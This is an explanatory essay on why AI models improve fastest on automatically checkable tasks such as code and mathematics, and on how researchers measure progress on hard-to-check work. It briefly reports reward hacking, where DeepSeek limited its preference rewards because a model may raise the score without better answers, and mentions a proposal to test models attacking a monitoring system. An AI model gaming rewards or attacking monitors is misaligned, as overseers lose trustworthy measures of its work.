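# How quickly AI models may improve at tasks without automated scores

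## How models learn from automated scores, and why checkable tasks came first

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and produces more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Since late 2024 the models have improved fastest at mathematics and programming, where another program can easily and reliably score the result by comparing it with an answer key or by running the code. Researchers call these tasks verifiable or checkable. Many other tasks are hard to check because no program can easily tell whether a company chose the right strategy or a scientist chose the right question. Researchers disagree about how soon models will become competent at such work, and their disagreement stems from how models learn.

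### Imitation, then practice

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts an enormous body of text, most of it by human writers, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the token that really came next more probable. The model learns some grammar, facts, styles of argument and programming conventions because they all help it predict the text. Nobody needs to score the predictions, because the text already contains the right answers, and this is as true of a legal brief as of a mathematical proof. Pretraining therefore gives checkable tasks no built-in advantage, though a developer can favour a subject by adding more text about it. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, classes pretraining as a form of imitation and argues that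 it tends towards human-level performance because the model learns to reproduce human work.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns by practice instead of imitation. Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a list of meetings and returns the smallest number of rooms that can hold them all. A test suite contains twenty lists with known answers. The model writes eight programs, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. Two pass all twenty tests and receive a reward of 1. The other six fail at least one test, perhaps one where a meeting begins at the minute another ends, and receive 0.

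The training algorithm now turns rewards into a direction for the update. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives each attempt an "advantage":

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the reward of the attempt, m the average reward of the group and s its standard deviation. With two passes in eight attempts, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. The update adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the passing programs more probable and those of the failing programs less probable, in proportion to these figures. If only one program had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, because rarer successes get larger advantages. To keep the change small, the algorithm caps how far one update can move any probability and penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model. If the model solved the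 exercise 25% of the time before the update, it might solve it 26% of the time when training moves on to the next exercise.

If all eight programs fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the case where all fail as a critical failure of the method. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the trade for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, and several said they want a task on which the model succeeds at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. This kind of training therefore needs some successes to start from. It makes a model reliable at what it already manages occasionally, and harder tasks come within reach as the easier ones become routine.

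The real numbers are far larger than eight. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each update used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million scored attempts. A human marker who spent five minutes on each attempt would need more than 200 years of full-time work. During the run, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model had no human-written solutions to copy during this training, only a reward for correct final answers in the required format, yet its answers grew longer and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches.

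The name for this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an openly documented family of models. The model earns 10 points if a program confirms its answer and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The training set held roughly 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can check. Training raised scores in each area it targeted but did not necessarily raise the average across all tests. A year later RLVR was standard practice. In his review of 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls it the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025).

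### Some terms

The meeting-room exercise and the computer that runs the programs make up a very small practice environment. Barber and Denain use "environment" to mean the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine their effect. A task adds an instruction and a grader. In one of their examples, the model must fix a bug in a code repository, and the grader runs the tests. In another, the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates on an imitation of the Airbnb website, and the grader checks the answer. Many people use "environment" to mean the surroundings, actions, instruction and grader together.

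Synthetic data means training text, tasks or solutions that models produce. For example, a developer can save the two passing programs and train the same model, or a smaller one, to imitate them as if they were human text. This approach depends less on the grader because imitation can start from one good example, while RL needs many attempts and a score that separates the better ones from the worse. Barber and Denain report that developers find this approach more practical where good examples are easy to produce and a reliable grader is hard to build, which is true of much professional work.

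The most common measure of progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that this does not mean the model can work alone for two hours. It also cautions that the human times are probably too long, because the people who set them knew less about each task than someone who does such work every day.

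METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, and 31 of these take a person eight hours or more. All of them are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months need other people. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of the measure, leaves open whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job without a manager's feedback. A long time horizon, though expressed in human working time, is therefore weaker evidence about planning and judgement than it appears.

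Planning means choosing and ordering steps whose consequences show only later, as when a hospital moves its wards to a new building without closing the emergency department. Judgement means choosing between options that all look defensible on the available evidence. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, gives an example from an app he built with a coding agent, a model that carries out programming work by itself. Users signed in with a Google account and paid through the payment company Stripe, and the agent matched payments to users by email address. The code looked plausible, and a test with the same address in both places would pass. But people often use different addresses, and some customers would have paid and received nothing. Open-ended work has no fixed specification, so part of the job is deciding what to do, as with the request "find out why patients stop coming back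 to the clinic, and do something about it."

Planning, judgement and open-ended work are not inherently hard to check. Chess requires planning, for example, and the result of the game scores it perfectly. But nobody has such a score for a large share of this work.

### Why mathematics and code

According to Toner, developers began with mathematics and code mainly because they could grade solutions at scale. When people do the grading, a model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay and wait for, and harder tasks need scarcer graders. Automated grading is limited instead by computing power, which the large companies were buying in great quantities. Toner adds that coding had already proved lucrative, the companies were full of people who understood it, and success at mathematics impresses people. These commercial motives would have pushed developers towards code even if other work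 had been equally easy to grade.

Toner also distinguishes being easy to check from having a definite answer. Whether a reaction will yield a given chemical has a definite answer, but somebody must run the experiment to learn it. RL would be better suited to writing a poem that has to meet a list of formal constraints, because a program can check the constraints at once, even though the task has no single right answer.

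The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned the point into a general claim. Some tasks take far longer to solve than to check, a sudoku for example. Others run the opposite way: anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, and it would take years to find out whether it does people good. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how checkable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He breaks checkability into five properties:

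- people agree on what a good solution is
- a check takes seconds
- many checks can run at the same time
- the score follows the real quality of the solution closely
- the score ranks solutions by degree, and does not only pass or fail them

The meeting-room exercise has the first four, and the developer can approximate the fifth by averaging over many exercises. But somebody had to write the twenty test cases first, a point Wei emphasizes. How checkable a task is therefore depends partly on whether people have done work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a good test suite, that turns a slow check into a fast one.

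The mechanism behind the law is sound, because an update has nothing to reinforce without a score that separates good attempts from bad. DeepSeek's experience also supports the claim that the speed of scoring matters. Guo and colleagues report that tests of larger software projects ran too slowly for extensive RL, and that their model improved little on such projects over its predecessor. This practical obstacle does not seem to have lasted. Karpathy says that coding agents began to give him large pieces of working code that he did not need to correct in December 2025. He is an expert programmer, though this is only one person's impression.

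Wei's historical evidence is weaker. He observes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that models have so far solved them. He adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, the record contains almost no hard-to-check tasks and therefore cannot show that models do badly on them. The word "proportional" in the law is not literal, because nobody has a unit for measuring checkability. The law can be used to rank tasks by how easy they are to train on, but not to predict when models will learn them.

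In *Verifiability*, Karpathy says more about the tasks at the bottom of the ranking. He asks whether a model can practise a task, which requires an environment that the developer can reset for each new attempt, that allows a great many attempts, and that rewards each one automatically. Where any of this is missing, he thinks a model might still learn the skill by generalising from other training ("fingers crossed", he adds) or by imitating human examples, which he considers a weaker method. He therefore expects a "jagged" frontier, with models surpassing top experts in some checkable subjects but lagging in creative and strategic work and in tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense.

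### What the lead of checkable tasks could mean

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that checkable tasks are ahead. They differ over the cause, and the cause decides what to forecast.

The lack of automated scores could be a lasting barrier. RL would then keep widening the gap between checkable tasks and the rest, because each increase in computing power allows more practice at checkable tasks and hardly any at the others. Guo and colleagues partly support this view. They expect machines to surpass people wherever a verifier exists, and they describe extending pure RL to tasks without a reliable reward as an open problem.

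Progress on tasks without automated scores could follow progress on checkable tasks after a delay. Toner asks where else developers can grade hard problems automatically, and how far skill will spill over from the areas they already grade. She guesses that developers will find some new gradable areas, which will cover a small part of what people want from AI, and that enough skill will then carry over that models will need only a few hundred or a few thousand hand-picked examples to learn each remaining field. If the delay were steady, a forecaster could add it to the date when models mastered a checkable task to estimate when they will master one without automated scores. Toner does not claim that the delay is steady or estimate its length.

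The jaggedness could instead mostly reflect where laboratories have spent their effort. By 2026 Karpathy had moved some way towards this view, explaining it as a combination of whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care". For example, he attributes GPT-4's large improvement over GPT-3.5 at chess to the many chess games that OpenAI had added to the pretraining text, though some observers saw it as general progress. He still finds models' taste in code poor and suspects that laboratories have no reward for it, or not a good enough one, but he sees no fundamental obstacle to improving it. He thinks people can make almost everything checkable to some extent, even writing, with a panel of models as judges. These are an experienced practitioner's opinions, and he offers no experiments to support them.

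DeepSeek's training record is close to an experiment, and it offers evidence both for and against the explanation from effort. Guo and colleagues tested their main model, DeepSeek-R1, after each stage of its training. A stage of RL aimed at reasoning raised its AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%, while its score on Arena-Hard, which compares models' answers to general requests, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The last stage added rewards from a separate model that predicts which answers people would prefer, and Arena-Hard rose from 75.6 to 92.3 over that stage. Performance on general requests therefore changed little while training targeted reasoning and rose sharply once it had its own reward, as the explanation from effort predicts. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because DeepSeek built its preference data with Arena-Hard's own prompt format. The team also limited the preference rewards to the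 final 400 of 1,700 updates, because it had found that with more of them the model may learn to raise the reward score without giving better answers. R1-Zero, whose mathematics answers were scored by a rule, had trained for 10,400 updates.

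## Working out why a task is hard to check

DeepSeek's preference rewards were instant and took little effort to produce, but they measured only what people would probably like. Researchers call tasks scored this way hard to check, but they also use the phrase for very different tasks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he is 90% sure of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, a page by the investment firm Wing, quotes his explanation of the remaining 10%. His main doubt is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, and writing a novel.

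A forecaster has to know why a task is hard to check before guessing how long it will stay that way, because more money, a better simulator or a better judge would help with some tasks and do little for others. Everyone will agree on whether a spacecraft has landed safely on Mars, but the answer comes years after the planning, and each attempt is very expensive and tests only one plan. A laboratory can find out fairly quickly whether a proposed gene-editing method cuts DNA in the right place, but thinking of the method is harder. A novel takes a few days to read, and its readers may never agree on whether it is good.

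### Cost, delay, disagreement and poor measures

Some tasks are hard to check only because checking is expensive. In a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware, and entries are ranked by training time. But testing each new idea requires a training run, and results vary by chance, so confirming a small gain takes repeated runs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run trying to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful verification showed that their gains were noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, respectively.

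Cost is probably the obstacle that developers will overcome first, because they can buy more checks and computing keeps getting cheaper. It will remain an obstacle longest for the most expensive experiments, because no company can try a thousand variants of its largest training run.

Spending more money helps much less when the difficulty is delay. Suppose a model writes a plan for the clinic whose patients stop coming back. Nobody knows whether the plan works until the attendance figures come in, perhaps six months later, though checking it then costs almost nothing. A developer can save today's plans and score them when the results arrive, or set past tasks with known outcomes that the model has not read about. A six-month wait is tolerable, but if the result takes ten years, the model that wrote the plan will be long obsolete, and the lesson may be out of date too.

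Waiting does not help where experts disagree. Cunningham (2025) points out in *LLM verification* that an unqualified person who makes a breakthrough in mathematics or machine learning can verify it, and that this has historically been much harder in soft disciplines such as economics. He adds that nobody would need to rely on an author's reputation if there were a perfect test of quality. So a field that relies heavily on reputation probably lacks a good test. Hiring more judges gives a more precise average of their opinions, but it does not settle whose opinion is right. A developer can pick one group of experts and train a model to satisfy them, but other experts will still dispute the results.

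Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* argues that questions such as how to live a good life call for "subjective intelligence", and that nobody can train, reinforce or validate it. This is too strong, because DeepSeek improved its model's results on general requests by training on predicted preferences, though that shows only that a model can learn what judges tend to like.

In other cases an automated score exists, but it measures something slightly different from the goal. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 real tasks from two large open-source code repositories. AI agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as it stood, because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality. Those models are old, but a score for working code has the same weakness whichever model is tested. A developer can partly fix this by adding automated checks for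 formatting and test coverage. General quality is harder to score, and training may raise the score without improving the code. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the risk of it led DeepSeek to limit its use of preference rewards.

How checkable a task looks also depends on the model. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes how well 12 models spanning three years reproduced one piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that there would have been nothing to grade, and an observer at the time could easily have concluded that the task itself was unverifiable. Finer measurement would have shown steady progress years before the task looked achievable. This is only one example, but it is a reason to distrust old lists of tasks considered unverifiable.

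### Tasks that nobody can repeat

Wei treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to create an RL environment. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives a counterexample in computer use, which means operating ordinary websites and applications through the screen, as a person does. Success is easy to verify, for example by checking whether an item was ordered on Etsy, but Patel finds that models have improved much more slowly at computer use than at coding and mathematics.

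He attributes some of this to pretraining, which includes much less high-quality material that combines text with images, and some to video, which quickly fills the context window (the amount of material a model can take in at once). He thinks people underrate the need for a task to also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that always responds in the same way and starts afresh each time. Coding is grindable because a thousand agents can each receive an identical copy of a repository with a missing feature, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through the same checkout on its site.

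Developers can get round this by building copies of Slack, Gmail and other applications, like the imitation Airbnb site that Barber and Denain describe. Patel thinks this takes a lot of labour for now, and he expects computer use to improve a great deal once models can write faithful copies themselves. His explanation is plausible, and it fits Karpathy's condition that a developer must be able to reset the environment. But his evidence is slow progress in a single field, which has several possible causes, and he gives no figures that would distinguish between them.

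For much other work, nobody knows how to build a realistic copy. Patel's examples are building a business, winning court cases, trading profitably for a day and helping a candidate win an election. A task can be impossible to repeat even when its result comes quickly. A trader knows the day's result by the evening, but a developer cannot rerun that day. The developer can replay recorded prices, but the recording does not show how other traders would have reacted to a large order.

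GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If a group holds only one attempt, its reward is the average, so the model learns nothing, whether the candidate won or lost. Other algorithms estimate the average differently and could let the model learn something, but they would need many elections. Suppose that spending more on radio raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 52%. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, it would take about 9,800 elections with the extra spending and 9,800 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the standard 5% significance level. A good simulator could run that many. There are far fewer real elections, and a tactic that wins votes in one decade may lose them in the next.

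People learn such work from much less experience than models do. Patel's rough, unsourced estimate is that models in training are a millionth as sample-efficient as people. He concludes that models must learn to get by on scarce and ambiguous evidence. Skills learned in simulators might carry over instead, but he doubts they will carry over far enough.

### Who can check, and when

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts tasks by who can check them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, his essay from spring 2026 ("SWE" is software engineering), has three classes:

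- tasks that the model can easily and cheaply check itself while it works
- tasks that the developer can readily check for training or evaluation, but that the model cannot easily check itself
- tasks that are harder to check for both

Writing a large program belongs in the first class if a good test suite exists to check it. Reading a medical scan could belong in the second if the developer knows from later biopsies which patients had cancer and the model sees only the scan. Greenblatt's impression is that the gap between the first two classes is much larger than the gap between the last two.

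He argues that a check that is easy to run helps both when the developer trains the model and when the model does the task. Given a big software project, a model can write its own tests, run them, fix what fails and continue until the budget runs out. It still makes bad decisions, but the tests expose many of them before they do lasting harm. In the medical scan example, the developer can train the model on biopsy results, but the model has nothing to check its reading against when it is used.

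Self-checking can matter a lot on a long job. Suppose a project takes 500 steps and the model makes a fatal mistake in 1% of them. It will complete the project about 0.7% of the time if it never notices its mistakes, and about 95% of the time if it catches and repairs 99% of them.

Greenblatt's evidence comes largely from his own trials, which used a scaffold (software that directs one or more models through a long job). He set models to work on two software projects that he thinks would take people between 3 and 30 person-years. The models completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. They set poor priorities, tended to stop too early and wrote low-quality code, but these faults were not catastrophic because the models kept iterating. He estimates that the time horizon for easily checked software work that needs few new ideas is about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks.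 He does not disclose the two projects, so outsiders cannot test his estimates. He also has no comparable measurements for the gap between the harder classes.

If he is right, a better training reward may help less than developers hope, because the model would still have no way to check its work during a task. It would help more to give the model a check it can run as it works, or to make it better at noticing its mistakes.

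A task can be easy to check and still require new ideas. Greenblatt counts an idea as new if it is not already on the internet. He also gave models an easily checked AI research task, improving something that people had already optimised well. They made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and slightly more than a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them. A test can show which of two designs is faster, but not how to come up with a new one. Software projects also differ in how much they need new ideas. Many consist of a large number of separate chores, but others, such as systems that run on many machines at once or programs built around difficult algorithms, are much harder to build up by small improvements.

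### Work that splits up easily

The big software projects may have gone well because they were easy to divide, and only partly because they were easy to check. If a company had thousands of programmers rewrite a program, each working on it for three days and knowing little about the rest, each could pick a failing test, look at how the old program handles that case, write the new code and run all the tests to make sure nothing else had broken. They would probably finish the rewrite, but it would be full of mistakes wherever the tests had gaps, and the code would be hard to maintain. Models' rewrites tend to have the same faults. On this view, the models have shown that they can do many short jobs, which is less impressive than doing one job that takes several years.

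Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, makes a related argument in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that longer software projects are easier to divide into separate tasks. Several people cannot usefully work together on debugging one failing test, and even a day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, has parts that keep affecting one another. But people can divide a month's work, and they nearly always divide a project of several years. Cotra compares long software projects to a school test with a hundred arithmetic questions, which is a hundred separate tasks of thirty seconds each. If the comparison held completely, models that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing others.

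She doubts that it does. People on a large project benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole that no list of assignments captures. She guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that sense might take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need, since this excludes length that comes only from the amount of work.

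The two explanations are hard to separate because dividing up work depends partly on being able to check it. A programmer who knows little about the rest of the program can contribute safely only if the tests catch what he breaks. But the explanations lead to different forecasts. If checkability is the main cause, a developer who finds a good automated score for a new kind of work should see a similar leap there. If divisibility is the main cause, the leap will be smaller for work that requires someone to keep the whole problem in mind, such as a mathematician spending a year on one conjecture. Greenblatt's optimisation task was easy to score automatically but yielded modest progress, which is some evidence for divisibility.

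### Messy tasks

Messy work is often hard to check, and it is easy to confuse being messy with being hard to check. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes what most benchmarks leave out. Real tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, it may be unclear what needs doing, and goals shift along the way. People may also disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well, which is the only one of these problems that is directly about checking.

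METR drew a similar distinction when it listed how its own tasks differ from real ones, in a list that Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. It lists automatic scoring separately from the absence of other agents, the loose limits on resources and the rarity of tasks that penalize mistakes. Poker has opponents, a limited supply of chips and penalties for mistakes, yet counting the chips gives an exact score. The bison-and-broccoli diet is a tidy task that involves nobody else, but it would take years to check.

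*“Messy” tasks vs. hard-to-verify tasks* describes how its author found models useful for feedback on a complex philosophical piece. He wondered whether this showed that their skill extends to hard-to-check work, and concluded that it probably did not. What makes a writer think "that suggestion seems reasonable" is messy, but it is easy to check whether the writer had that reaction. The purpose of the feedback, though, was to give readers better-informed and more sensible views, and nobody had checked whether it did. How reasonable a suggestion seems to the writer may be only weakly related to whether it helps readers in this way, and if so, the feedback would still look just as impressive.

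Karpathy suggests that ordinary software easily automates what people can specify, while trained models easily automate what people can verify. This helps explain such successes, because nobody could write a rule for what readers will find helpful, but a developer can observe their reactions many thousands of times. Impressive performance on messy work is therefore good evidence about hard-to-check work only if somebody has followed up the results.

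Benchmarks seldom help to separate the effects of messiness from those of lacking a check, because they tend to leave out tasks with either. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that automated scoring favours clear-cut tasks. *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzy if it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to tell whether the goal has been met. It suggests that long software projects may contain more such tasks than existing evaluations do. When a model does worse at office work than on a benchmark, the cause could be messiness, the lack of a check, or both.

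### Five tasks compared

Rewriting a program is the easiest of the five tasks below to check, because the old program supplies the right output for almost any input. Booking travel is nearly as easy to check. The model can compare the confirmation with the request, but it needs copies of the websites to practise on, and the traveller may have had preferences he did not mention.

Planning an election campaign and writing a novel are hard to check for nearly opposite reasons. An election has a clear winner, but the result comes only once, at the end, and a good plan can still lose. A model can easily write a thousand novels, but readers will disagree about which are good. A realistic simulation of voters would help check campaign plans but not novels, which need a judge with reliable taste. Choosing a research direction has most of these difficulties, and nobody learns what the rejected directions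 would have produced.

Greenblatt devised his classes with software in mind, so placing the other tasks in them is a matter of judgement.

| Task | Main difficulty in checking | Can a model practise it thousands of times? | Who can readily check it? | Need for new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a program in another language | Tests miss some behaviour and much of the code's quality | Yes | The model, while it works | Low |
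| Booking travel | The traveller's unstated wishes | Yes, on copies of the websites | The model, for most of the task | Low |
| Choosing a research direction | Costly experiments, late results and disagreement among experts | Only where experiments are small and cheap | Neither the model nor the developer | High |
| Planning an election campaign | One late result, which also depends on luck and opponents | Not without a realistic simulation of voters | Neither: the developer can look up who won, but not whether the plan was good | Medium |
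| Writing a novel | Readers disagree, and sales and prizes are only proxies for quality | Yes, but without an agreed score | Neither, though both can estimate what readers will like | High |

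## Measuring ability and its growth without an answer key

When a task has no answer key, such as choosing a research direction, researchers can compare a model's choice with an expert's, count how much of a job the model got right, or measure how much computing it needed to match an expert's result. In 2026 they tried all three, mostly on AI research, and found growth rates ranging from nothing detectable to a doubling every three months.

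### Agreement with experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. For example, one proposal would test whether a model attacks a monitoring system more successfully after working under it. A Claude model wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed it in pairs and could change their scores.

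Baig and colleagues found that researchers' preferences between proposals for the same question initially matched 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not help. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. The team therefore kept only those judgements, dropped every pair whose scores were less than two points apart, and limited each proposal to at most ten pairs. It estimates that other researchers would agree with the label on 77% of the remaining 92 pairs.

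The 77% is a rough estimate. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from people who had not discussed it with the person who set the label, and compared the two. The estimate ranges from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the team removes to enforce the limit of ten. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

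The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. As a share of the distance from guessing to the human level, that is:

(60 − 50) / (77 − 50) = 10 / 27 ≈ 37%

With 92 pairs, the standard error of the 60% is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or about 5 points, so the 95% margin is about 10 points either side. This means Fable 5 could be anywhere from 0% to 74% of the way to the human level. The true range is wider, because the pairs are drawn from the same 50 proposals and so aren't independent, and because the human level is also uncertain.

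Fable 5's score is also the highest of 19, so luck may have raised it. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best score would average about 60%. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, and it scored 62% on the 52 pairs that remain after removing the four most frequent proposals. It did best, at 69%, on pairs of proposals written for different questions, when it could see the questions. It scored only 31% on the 18 pairs written for the same question. Models' written justifications suggest that they were judging how well each proposal answered the question, which the instructions told them to ignore. When the team hid the question, the accuracy of five leading models on the same-question pairs rose by an average of 17 points. Part of the shortfall therefore seems to come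 from models applying the wrong criterion, which is probably easier to correct than poor judgement.

There is no visible trend over time. The five models released between October 2025 and February 2026 average 50%, and the fourteen released between April and July average 52%. A benchmark this small could easily miss a gain of a few points, so this is weak evidence that judgement has not improved, but it is evidence against a very large improvement over those nine months.

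### What filtering for agreement leaves out

The filtering made the labels more trustworthy by removing the difficult cases. After discussion, only 65 of the 353 comparisons between proposals for the same question were made with strong confidence, and the two-point gap requirement removed most of those. The remaining pairs are mostly ones in which somebody saw a clear winner. People who choose research projects for a living can usually reject clear losers quickly and spend their time on close calls, which TASTE hardly tests.

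Some of the discarded disagreement was noise. Baig and colleagues used a model to help classify 129 disagreements from recordings of the discussions. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and another 21% came from weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently. In these cases, one researcher may have seen something the others missed. Because nobody carried out the proposals, we don't know who was right.

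This also limits how high the measure can reach. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them, so it would score like a model with worse judgement. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model could also gain by learning that person's preferences. The comparison with people is also uneven because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including four in discussion, while the models had nobody to talk to. The researchers' 77% therefore reflects their judgement after discussion. Fable 5's 60% shouldn't be compared with their 53% before discussion, however, because the 53% comes from unfiltered and therefore harder pairs.

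*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger measure, built partly on the same principle, that does show growth. The index combines three tests of reasoning about questions that neither experiments nor proofs can practically settle. The team, most of whom work at Redwood Research, built it with Anthropic.

The main test has 60% of the weight and contains 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. Experts rated how good each argument is. Epoch AI explains that a model's score is the correlation between its ratings of the same arguments and the experts' ratings, multiplied by 100. Another 20% comes from a consistency test, which needs no expert opinion about the answers. For example, a model is inconsistent if it gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone, whatever A and B are. The last 20%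 comes from 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory.

Cooper and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would score only about 85 on the main test, because experts' ratings are noisy. This puts the index's ceiling at 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 73.6 in August 2026, give or take 2.1. Scores have risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024.

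Opus 5 scored 51% on TASTE, no better than chance, though it looks strong on the other measure of agreement with experts. The index has many more items and covers a longer period, which makes a trend easier to see. The tasks also differ, because everything needed to judge an argument may be on the page, while the value of a research proposal depends on experiments that nobody has run. In addition, 40% of the index does not measure agreement with experts' opinions. Fable 5 already answers 98% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so that part can show almost no further progress. A weakness of the main test is that a single researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments. On the arguments that several people rated, the raters agreed with each other more than people agreed with models.

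Extending the straight line far into the future would be misleading. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect scores on the main test to start approaching the maximum in about a year. After that, the index will flatten even if models keep improving at this kind of reasoning.

### Partial credit

By contrast, the test that gave 12 models the same piece of research to reproduce measured how much of the correct result each attempt contained. Its author could count this because they knew what a correct result looked like.

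The models had to rebuild an experiment from a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei on debate as a way to supervise AI. In the experiment, a small neural network acts as the judge and must identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two players take turns choosing which pixels the judge sees, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each player plans its moves with a search algorithm. The author listed 14 requirements for a correct version and gave each model three attempts.

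Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole. Most attempts by GPT-5 and its successors substantially succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, although the ability seems to arrive all at once on a pass/fail scale. GPT-3.5 could define the digit classifier but not the rest. One of o1's three attempts included a real search and debate, and the versions by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but contained subtle errors.

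A little arithmetic shows why the two scales differ so much. Suppose a model meets each requirement with the same probability, independently of the others. It then gets all 14 right with that probability raised to the fourteenth power:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 87% |

When a job has many requirements that must all be met, somebody who looks only at finished work would barely notice a model improving from 50% to 80% on each one. The much smaller improvement from 90% to 99% turns a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Real requirements are not independent, but the pattern still holds.

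The author suspects that something similar is happening with tasks such as proposing research ideas, where each generation of models may be getting closer to usable work without reaching it. This is possible, but the experiment does not show it. The author could write the 14 requirements because other people had already done the research and published it. No such list exists for a research direction that nobody has tried. A list for a novel could require a consistent plot and distinct characters, but a dull book can meet every requirement.

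Partial credit can mislead even when the list of requirements is good. One of the subtle errors was a missing minus sign on the liar's turns, which made the two players cooperate when they should have competed. An attempt with only that error might meet nearly all the requirements, but its results would be worthless as a test of debate. In work that relies heavily on judgement, the last unmet requirement may be the one that matters, such as noticing that the question is wrong, and a model could get credit for everything else for years without meeting it.

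Models may produce no usable output whether or not their ability is growing. Blind comparisons could distinguish the two cases without a list of requirements. If experts preferred the newer of two unusable proposals more and more often, something would be improving. Baig and colleagues tried a small version of this in December 2025, entering two model-written proposals in a real selection round without telling the selectors. One ranked 37th of 74 and the other last. They had picked the two from 40, so the result reflects human selection as well as the models' ability, and a single round cannot show a trend. But laboratories could repeat the exercise with each new generation of models.

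### Computing saved

Judgement also affects how much work it takes to get a result, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a separate project from TASTE, measured this with 8 tasks, 24 human experts and 20 models.

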